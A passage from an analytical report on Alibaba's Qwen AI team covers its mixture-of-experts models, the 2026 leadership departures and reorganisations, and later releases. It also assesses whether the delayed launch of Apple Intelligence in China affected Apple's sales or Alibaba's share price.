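Alibaba's management closely followed the company's response to DeepSeek. In February 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said the company's "primary objective" was now artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level intellectual abilities (Fortune, 2025). Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, repeatedly asked executives about progress on the next model. According to Lucia, employees put mattresses under their desks for naps, and some slept only a handful of hours in the final week.

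Alibaba released that model, Qwen3, in April 2025 as eight open-weight models that could reason at length about hard problems or answer easy ones immediately.

The largest Qwen3 model had 235 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word). This one was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters among many smaller networks called "experts". Each layer has a router that scores the experts for the current token and sends it to the few with the highest scores. The model then combines their results and passes them to the next layer. The largest Qwen3 model used 22 billion parameters for each token, about 9% of the total.

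This lowers running costs because a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Activating 22 billion parameters instead of all 235 billion reduces the total from about 470 billion operations per token to about 44 billion. The model can still use the other experts for other tokens.

The design doesn't save memory to the same degree. Any token may need any expert, so the operator normally keeps the whole model loaded, which takes about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A model this large belongs in a data centre, which is also where Qwen handles requests from Siri. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has said whether the Qwen models that serve iPhones use this design, but lower costs per answer would matter to a service with millions of potential users.

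### The departures of early 2026

Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding model, left in January 2026 and joined Meta. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, resigned on 3 March and announced it on X early the next morning in a post that ended "bye my beloved qwen". Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned on 4 March, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, which Reuters cited in The Standard's *Alibabas Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year*. Several younger researchers reportedly quit the same day.

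Lin was the most serious loss. He was 32 and the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks, and the team saw him as the person who set its direction. One investor predicted that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind "if this group really leaves". Alibaba's shares fell 4% on the afternoon of the announcement, but the Hong Kong market was down 2.8% because of the Iran war, so Lin's exit can explain only a small part of the drop.

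The team had published four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as smartphones on 2 March, and Elon Musk had praised them, so the resignations did not follow an obvious failure. But Recode China AI described Qwen3.5-Plus, a larger model, as good but not the best open model available, and said that the Chinese start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had been catching up for six months.

### What the dispute was about

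Neither Lin nor Alibaba gave a public reason for the resignation. The fullest account comes from the Chinese business site 36Kr, which spoke to several members of the team. Cheng's English version, *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, was published on KrASIA. It describes employees' complaints in detail but doesn't establish which, if any, made Lin resign.

#### Reorganisation

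Qwen had its own infrastructure team, as well as teams for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which refines how it follows instructions and reasons. According to a person familiar with the matter, Lin had wanted since 2025 to bring work on language, images, video and code closer together because he thought this would make training more efficient. His team proposed merging with the group behind Wan, Alibaba's video model. When that failed, the team built its own image model.

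Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research unit that included Qwen, reportedly planned instead to split Qwen into groups for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, then combine them with other teams in the lab. Lin would have managed much less. The plan was reasonable in that Qwen had expanded into images, voice and robotics, where it overlapped with colleagues' work, and larger specialist groups could have avoided building the same thing twice. But Lin would have needed several other managers to agree before he could change one stage of training in response to a problem in another.

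Alibaba had also recruited Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind, who joined in January and soon moved to Tongyi Lab. Employees expected him to run post-training, which was Yu's job. 36Kr found that his role and reporting line were still under discussion on 4 March, so rumours that he would replace Lin were unconfirmed.

#### Hiring and computing power

Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people, and the whole effort at Tongyi Lab involved a few hundred. ByteDance's equivalent team reportedly had close to 2,000. Alibaba was trying to compete at the frontier with this smaller staff while also publishing hundreds of open-weight models.

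The chip shortage annoyed employees more because Alibaba was selling computing power to other companies. They asked why a start-up could easily buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's researchers didn't have enough. This may be partly because renting chips to customers brings in money immediately, while an experiment may bring in none. Qwen's consumer app also grew from 31 million monthly users in January to 203 million in February after a Lunar New Year promotion, and serving them takes chips that researchers could otherwise use for training.

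#### Open models and revenue

Alibaba was also trying to work out whether giving models away reduced sales of paid access to them, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Recode China AI argued that management was no longer satisfied with downloads and adaptations by outside developers, and also wanted Qwen to bring in business customers and app users. That would have been a real change for a team that had built its reputation on open models.

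However, an AI-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) says that insiders credited the open-source strategy to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab. Zhou Jingren had also recruited Zhou Hao. It would therefore be too simple to see Lin as defending openness against his managers.

### Management's reply

Alibaba called an emergency meeting of Tongyi Lab around noon on 4 March, about twelve hours after Lin's post. Eddie Wu attended, and executives told staff that Qwen was the company's top priority. They said the reorganisation was an expansion that would add people and resources, and had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that management had communicated the changes poorly.

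The answers on computing power were weaker. Zhou Jingren acknowledged that the team had long been short of resources and attributed the gap between Qwen and outside customers to "several historical factors". He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details. According to Recode China AI, he also suggested that he had lost influence inside the company.

Wu accepted Lin's resignation on 5 March. In a letter to staff that day, Alibaba promised to invest more, hire more and continue its open-source releases. Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming, would coordinate a new task force to speed up model development, according to VnExpress' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). This gave Qwen senior backing, but the letter as reported did not specify how much computing power the team would get.

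### Who led Qwen afterwards

Zhou Jingren took over temporarily. The team had no permanent head for more than six months, while Alibaba kept changing the organisation around it.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 March | Zhou Jingren takes temporary charge of Qwen |
| 16 March | Alibaba combines several AI units in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub |
| April | Alibaba sets up a group technology committee and a business unit for its Tongyi models |
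| 8 June | The model unit becomes part of Token Foundry, which Wu oversees directly |
| August | Alibaba groups its model lab with Qwen's consumer and office products |
| 21 September | The agenda for Alibaba's annual cloud conference lists Liu Dayiheng as head of Qwen's language models |

Caixin Global (2026) reported the March change, and *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026) reported the June change. A DoNews column reported the steps in April and August. Digitimes reported that Zhou Jingren became Alibaba's chief scientist in June and moved to a new institute for long-term research. It is unclear who ran Qwen from day to day between June and September.

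The DoNews column argued that each new title gave Zhou Jingren less control over products, and that Alibaba now cared more about how many tokens it sold than how its models scored. It also offered a kinder interpretation, that Alibaba wanted to depend less on any one person, as it had good reason to after losing Lin.

Liu joined Alibaba in 2021 and worked on several generations of Qwen, and at the March meeting he had put the team's questions to management. DoNews, citing LatePost, wrote that he was running pre-training when Lin left and also oversaw post-training and coding. Two employees told The Information that his appointment made the leadership clearer after the repeated reorganisations (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*).

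Rumours about the team continued in late November, when an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao had left. Alibaba denied it, pointed out that the article had got a character of his name wrong, and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

In August, Lin announced a start-up in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, which develops AI agents for digital and physical tasks. Its backers include Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

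### What the team released by late 2026

Qwen continued to make progress after the departures. On 16 November, eight months after Lin left, Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest open Qwen3 model. Alibaba said it scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. The investor who predicted a long delay could still have been partly right, because nobody outside Alibaba knows when the old team would have finished the model.

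Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. The change was less abrupt than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests by contrasting the model with earlier Qwen flagships. 36Kr was already writing about Alibaba's closed flagship models in March. In April, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) described closing the most advanced models as a way for Alibaba to offset its costs and escape the industry's price war.

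Alibaba has kept its March promise for its smaller models, which remain open, but not for its best one. In early December it published Qwen4-35B-A3B under a licence that allows commercial use. This is another mixture-of-experts model, with about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active at a time, and it accepts text, images and video, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

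Developers also kept using Qwen. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 2 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (Fortune, 2026). Downloads are a crude measure because automated systems can fetch the same model many times, and many of these downloads were probably of models that Lin's team made. But the number of Qwen adaptations by outside developers also rose, from about 180,000 in early 2026 to more than 300,000 in August.

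Computing power seems to have remained a constraint. Wu told investors in November that the pace of model development would become "more controllable" as Alibaba added capacity in 2027 and 2028. By then the company was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

### Did any of this delay Apple Intelligence?

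There is no published evidence that the resignations affected Apple's project. 36Kr, Reuters and Recode China AI do not mention the project in their accounts of the resignations. Christoffel and MacTech relayed Mark Gurman's comments on the accidental release that month, in which he cited only the missing approval and no problem at Alibaba.

The dates also make a link unlikely. The resignations came too late to explain why Apple missed the May 2025 date. Gurman wrote on 30 March 2026 that the product had been ready "for months". If he meant at least two, it was finished by the end of January, before Lin and Yu resigned in March. Hui left in January, possibly before the product was ready, but he worked on a coding model, which has little to do with Siri or Writing Tools. Gurman gave no exact date, though, and may have meant only Apple's part of the work.

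In August, MacRumors (2026) relayed a report that Alibaba had helped with Apple's own Chinese model. It is not publicly known when Alibaba helped or whether Qwen's researchers were involved. If they were still working on the model that spring, the loss of senior colleagues could have slowed them. Even so, the CAC completed Apple's filing in July, while the reorganisations were under way.

Alibaba's internal changes could more plausibly have affected the work of connecting Siri to Qwen, some of which probably happened after July. But Apple could not have launched before the MIIT renewed the iPhone permits on 29 September, so trouble at Qwen could have delayed the launch only after that date. The first test version came just five weeks later.

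## What did the delay cost Apple and Alibaba?

The delay had no visible effect on Apple's overall sales in China. Revenue there rose 38% in the last quarter of 2025 and 21% in the quarter to September 2026, although iPhones on the mainland still lacked Apple Intelligence. Apple might have sold more phones with the features, but there is no published estimate of how many more. Alibaba's loss is harder to measure because neither company has disclosed who pays whom.

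### Apple's sales since 2024

Apple reports combined revenue from all its products and services in Greater China, which covers mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Research firms estimate shipments, the number of phones that manufacturers send out for sale.

Apple's shipments in China fell 17% in 2024, including a 25% drop in the fourth quarter, while Huawei's rose 37% over the year, according to the AI-written digest attached to Caixin Global's article on the Alibaba deal. The digest also lists an 11% fall in Greater China revenue, which seems to refer to the December quarter. Yang reported that revenue fell a further 2.3% in the March 2025 quarter.

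Revenue was also weak in the September 2025 quarter, at $14.5 billion against the $16.4 billion analysts had expected, according to Capital Brief's *Apple shares swing as record sales, earnings beat offset by China miss*. It then grew at its fastest rate in several years in the iPhone 17's first full quarter, Song wrote in *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound*. In the September 2026 quarter, revenue again missed the forecast, which was $18.75 billion, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). Revenue was also 6.8% lower than in the June quarter, which implies June-quarter revenue of about $18.8 billion.

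| Quarter ending | Greater China revenue | Change over a year | Change in Apple's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −3.6% | +8% |
| December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% | +16% |
| September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% | +12% |

Apple Intelligence was available in most of Apple's other markets throughout this period. If its absence had badly damaged sales in China, sales growth there should have lagged behind the rest of the company. It did in the first of these quarters, but in the other two, sales in China grew roughly twice as fast as in the rest of the company.

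Part of the 38% rise reflects a weak quarter the year before. If the digest's 11% fall refers to the December 2024 quarter, revenue went from about $20.8 billion in late 2023 to $18.5 billion and then to $25.5 billion, which is still a 23% increase over two years.

The missed forecasts say little about AI. Analysts knew that the features were missing in China and could allow for it in their estimates.

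### Did Apple lose buyers to Huawei and Xiaomi?

Huawei, Honor, Oppo and Vivo began promoting AI features in the second half of 2023, according to the Caixin Global digest. A year later, Apple built its iPhone 16 marketing around Apple Intelligence, which Chinese buyers could not use. PhoneArena wrote that iPhone 16 sales in China suffered as a result and recovered only after Apple offered discounts. By its account, customers who wanted AI on their phones bought from Chinese companies instead.

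Apple did not release Apple Intelligence anywhere until October 2024, so its absence from China can't explain why Apple's shipments fell earlier that year. It could have hurt iPhone 16 sales in the fourth quarter, but the features then worked only in English and would have been of limited use to most Chinese buyers even with the CAC's approval. The delay began with the missed launch of May 2025, so it can't have caused any sales Apple lost in 2024.

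Sales had begun to recover by the time Apple missed that launch. iDownloadBlog cited the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that iPhone sales rose 15% in April and May 2025 compared with a year earlier. The figure appears in a passage about China but may not cover China alone. The iPhone 17, which reached Chinese shops that September without Apple Intelligence, is better evidence. PhoneArena called it very popular in China despite the missing features, and Apple's revenue for the following quarter supports this.

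By the summer of 2026, Apple's rivals had offered AI features for almost three years. *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's estimates of how those rivals did that quarter in a shrinking market.

| Company | Share of shipments, Q3 2025 | Share of shipments, Q3 2026 | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 15.2% | 21.1% | +17.3% |
| Apple | 15.8% | 17.8% | −4.3% |
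| Oppo | 15.9% | 15.5% | −17.6% |
| Vivo | 17.2% | 15.3% | −24.9% |
| Xiaomi | 14.7% | 13.8% | −20.4% |
| Honor | 14.4% | 13.0% | −24.2% |
| Whole market | | | −15.4% |

These percentages imply that Apple shipped about half a million fewer phones than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped about 1.8 million more. Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Honor together shipped about nine million fewer. Some iPhone owners may well have moved to Huawei, but Xiaomi had a far worse year than Apple despite its AI features.

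Huawei is the only rival that fits the argument. IDC credited its growth to a broad range of phones and fairly modest price increases, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026), and the summary does not mention AI. Jing Daily's *Apple gets approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* presented the Qwen features in July as Apple's bet on narrowing Huawei's lead. IDC puts that lead at 3.3 percentage points, but Counterpoint's figures, 21.3% for Huawei and 19.5% for Apple, put it at 1.8, according to 金融界's *中国智能手机三季度出货量降10%* (2026). Estimates of the overall market decline also differ, with Counterpoint at 10% and Omdia at 12%, according to Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013*.

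### Other causes, and the limits of the figures

Prices explain at least some of Apple's recovery. Apple discounted the iPhone 16, and from January 2025 the Chinese government subsidised phones costing up to 6,000 yuan by as much as 500 yuan. The basic iPhone 17 qualified at its list price of 5,999 yuan and came with twice the storage of the basic iPhone 16. Buyers who cared mainly about price had good reasons to choose it whether or not it had AI.

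The choice of phones on sale mattered too. Tim Cook blamed the weak September 2025 quarter on the late arrival of an iPhone that works only with an eSIM, a digital SIM card, Capital Brief reported. That phone, the iPhone Air, was not yet on sale in China. A year later, the new iPhones sold better than expected, but Apple had fewer models and its total shipments fell, according to IDC. Apple (2026) named only three new iPhones in its results, the 18 Pro, the 18 Pro Max and the Duo. 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026) noted that the quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales.

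The cost of memory chips rose sharply in 2026. Chinese manufacturers made fewer phones and concentrated on the more profitable ones, according to Counterpoint data in 观察者网's *苹果最新财报* (2026). Apple sells mostly expensive phones, whose prices depend less on the cost of memory. It could therefore gain market share from Xiaomi and Vivo even if many buyers wanted AI features, so the IDC table doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent to them.

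Revenue and shipments also moved in opposite directions in the September 2026 quarter. Apple's revenue in Greater China rose 21%, while IDC estimated that its shipments in China fell 4.3%. A shift towards more expensive iPhones could explain this, as could stronger sales of other products. Worldwide, Mac revenue grew 23.7% in the quarter and iPhone revenue 17.5%, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). The Greater China revenue figure also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Apple did not need the CAC's clearance.

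None of this rules out a substantial loss. If the missing features cost Apple 3% of its Greater China revenue in the December 2025 quarter, the loss was almost $800 million. Without it, growth would have been about 42% instead of 38%, but nobody could have detected that loss from the results alone. A good estimate would need surveys of people who considered an iPhone and bought something else, or data on which brands buyers switched between. Sales after the public release will also be hard to interpret, because the iPhone Duo went on sale in China only a few months earlier.

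### Alibaba's share price

News of the deal moved Alibaba's shares several times, but other things were happening in the market on each occasion.

Alibaba's shares first jumped on 11 February 2025, when The Information reported the partnership, two days before Joe Tsai confirmed it. In New York they rose by as much as 8.6% that day but closed only 1.3% higher, according to the Caixin Global digest. In Hong Kong they closed 8% higher the next day, at HK$113.3, according to CGTN's *Alibaba shares soar after reported AI partnership with Apple* (2025). Investors were already buying Chinese AI shares after DeepSeek's success, and Fortune's *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (2025) described the Apple report as "another shot in the arm".

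On 19 May 2025, after the New York Times reported that Washington was examining the deal, Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong. The index of large Chinese companies listed there was down 1.4% at one point. Yang reported that the shares had already been falling for several days because quarterly revenue had disappointed investors.

The CAC's clearance in July 2026 lifted Alibaba's American-listed shares by 3.7%, according to The Next Web. In Hong Kong the next morning, Alibaba and Baidu were up more than 4%. But the Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks large technology companies listed there, was up 3%, and the video app Kuaishou, which has no known part in the deal, was up more than 6%, according to a market report on Sina. A week earlier, Alibaba had gained 12% in a day, which Feng (2026) attributed to hopes for its chips and earnings in *Why Alibaba shares just scored their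 strongest gains in Hong Kong*.

Alibaba and Apple announced the partnership on Saturday, 31 October 2026. On Monday Alibaba rose in Hong Kong along with most technology shares, and the Hang Seng Tech index gained 2.25%, 凤凰网 reported. Alibaba's New York shares were up more than 5% during trading, at $103.23, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴涨逾5%* (2026). The Hong Kong shares gained only 0.1% on Tuesday, 金融界 reported.

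On 5 November, the day after the test version came out, Alibaba's shares rose more than 8%. 东方财富网's *港股科网股走强，国行苹果AI开放测试Siri接入千问* (2026) linked that day's rally in technology shares to the Apple news. The news can explain only part of the rally. The index rose 5.55%, and the games company NetEase gained more than Alibaba did, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨3.67% 阿里巴巴涨超8%* (2026).

#### Why a one-day move is weak evidence

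The simplest way to estimate how much a piece of news moved a company's shares is to subtract the movement of the index, which approximates what the shares would have done without the news. By this measure, Alibaba gained a little over one percentage point on the morning of 16 July and about two and a half on 5 November. These gains also include the effects of any other news about Alibaba and ordinary day-to-day variation. They are small for shares that can gain 12% in a day for reasons unconnected with Apple.

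A share price also responds to changes in what investors expect. If they thought the deal was worth $10 billion to Alibaba, and the CAC's clearance raised the chance of a launch from 70% to 90%, the company's value should rise by 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion. The deal could therefore be valuable even though the shares moved little in July, and we can learn little about its total value by adding up the gains from every announcement.

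The February 2025 jump looks too large to reflect the deal alone. Fortune (2025) reported that a 19% rise in September 2025, after strong AI and cloud sales, added more than $50 billion to Alibaba's market value. At that rate, February's 8% jump would be worth over $20 billion, more than Apple's revenue from Greater China in most quarters. An optional chatbot on one company's phones seems unlikely to bring Alibaba so much. Investors may have taken Apple's choice as a sign that Qwen would win other customers too, or they may have been caught up in the rally.

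Much of the gain did not last. Each of Alibaba's American shares represents eight Hong Kong shares, so the New York price on 2 November 2026 was equal to about HK$101 per Hong Kong share. That was roughly 11% below the Hong Kong closing price on the day after the first report, even though the partnership was by then official.

### What is the deal worth to Alibaba?

Neither company has disclosed any payment, and *AI丨阿里與蘋果達成合作 千問集成至Apple智能*, a detailed account of their announcement in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報, gives no price. Apple could be paying Alibaba for each request, or Alibaba could be paying Apple for its place on the phone. They could also have agreed to exchange Qwen's answers for access to Apple's customers, with no money involved.

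The most common argument that Alibaba will profit is that wider use of Qwen will bring its cloud business more inference, the computing needed to produce a model's answers. EconoTimes' *Apple Plans China Qwen Tests as Citi Keeps Alibaba Buy Rating* (2026) reports that the American bank Citi expects this. The benefit depends on how much people use Qwen and on who pays, because Alibaba bears the cost of every answer unless Apple or the users cover it. The added inference would also take up chips, which the Qwen team has been short of.

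Alibaba could earn money indirectly. People who log in with a Qwen account may start using Alibaba's own app, where it can sell them other services. Citi called Apple's choice a strong endorsement of Alibaba's AI, according to 中金在线's *大行评级丨花旗* (2026). Such an endorsement could help Alibaba win business customers. But Alibaba's promise about training rules out one common benefit of running a chatbot, and use may be modest at first because Qwen is optional and the release lacks Siri AI.

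The delay appears to have cost Alibaba an opportunity of unknown size and may have let it postpone some spending, but it did not hold back the rest of the company's AI business. In May 2025 Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, warned that American resistance to the deal put potential cloud revenue at risk and that Alibaba might delay research and capital spending. The results behind the September rise in Alibaba's shares showed that cloud revenue had grown 26% and sales of AI products had more than doubled, although the Apple deal had not brought it any iPhone users in China.

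### Did Apple have "much more to lose"?

Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba if it walks away from the AI deal". He argued that without a Chinese AI partner, Apple's phones would eventually "lose competitiveness".

He was probably right about the stakes. Apple earns about $14 billion to $26 billion a quarter in Greater China, mostly from products that compete with phones offering AI. The deal is a small addition to Alibaba's business. A modest loss of customers could cost Apple more than Alibaba would ever earn from Siri.

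His prediction about competitiveness has not come true so far. Apple's revenue recovered and its share of shipments rose while it went another year and a half without AI features in China. AI on phones seems to have mattered less to Chinese buyers than he and many others assumed, at least compared with price and hardware.

Still, Ling was talking about Apple abandoning the deal, which would have been more serious than a delay. People who bought an iPhone 16 or 17 in China could reasonably expect the features to arrive in a later update, as Apple had told iPhone 16 buyers they would. If Apple had abandoned the deal, buyers would have had no such prospect, and some might have chosen a Huawei phone instead.
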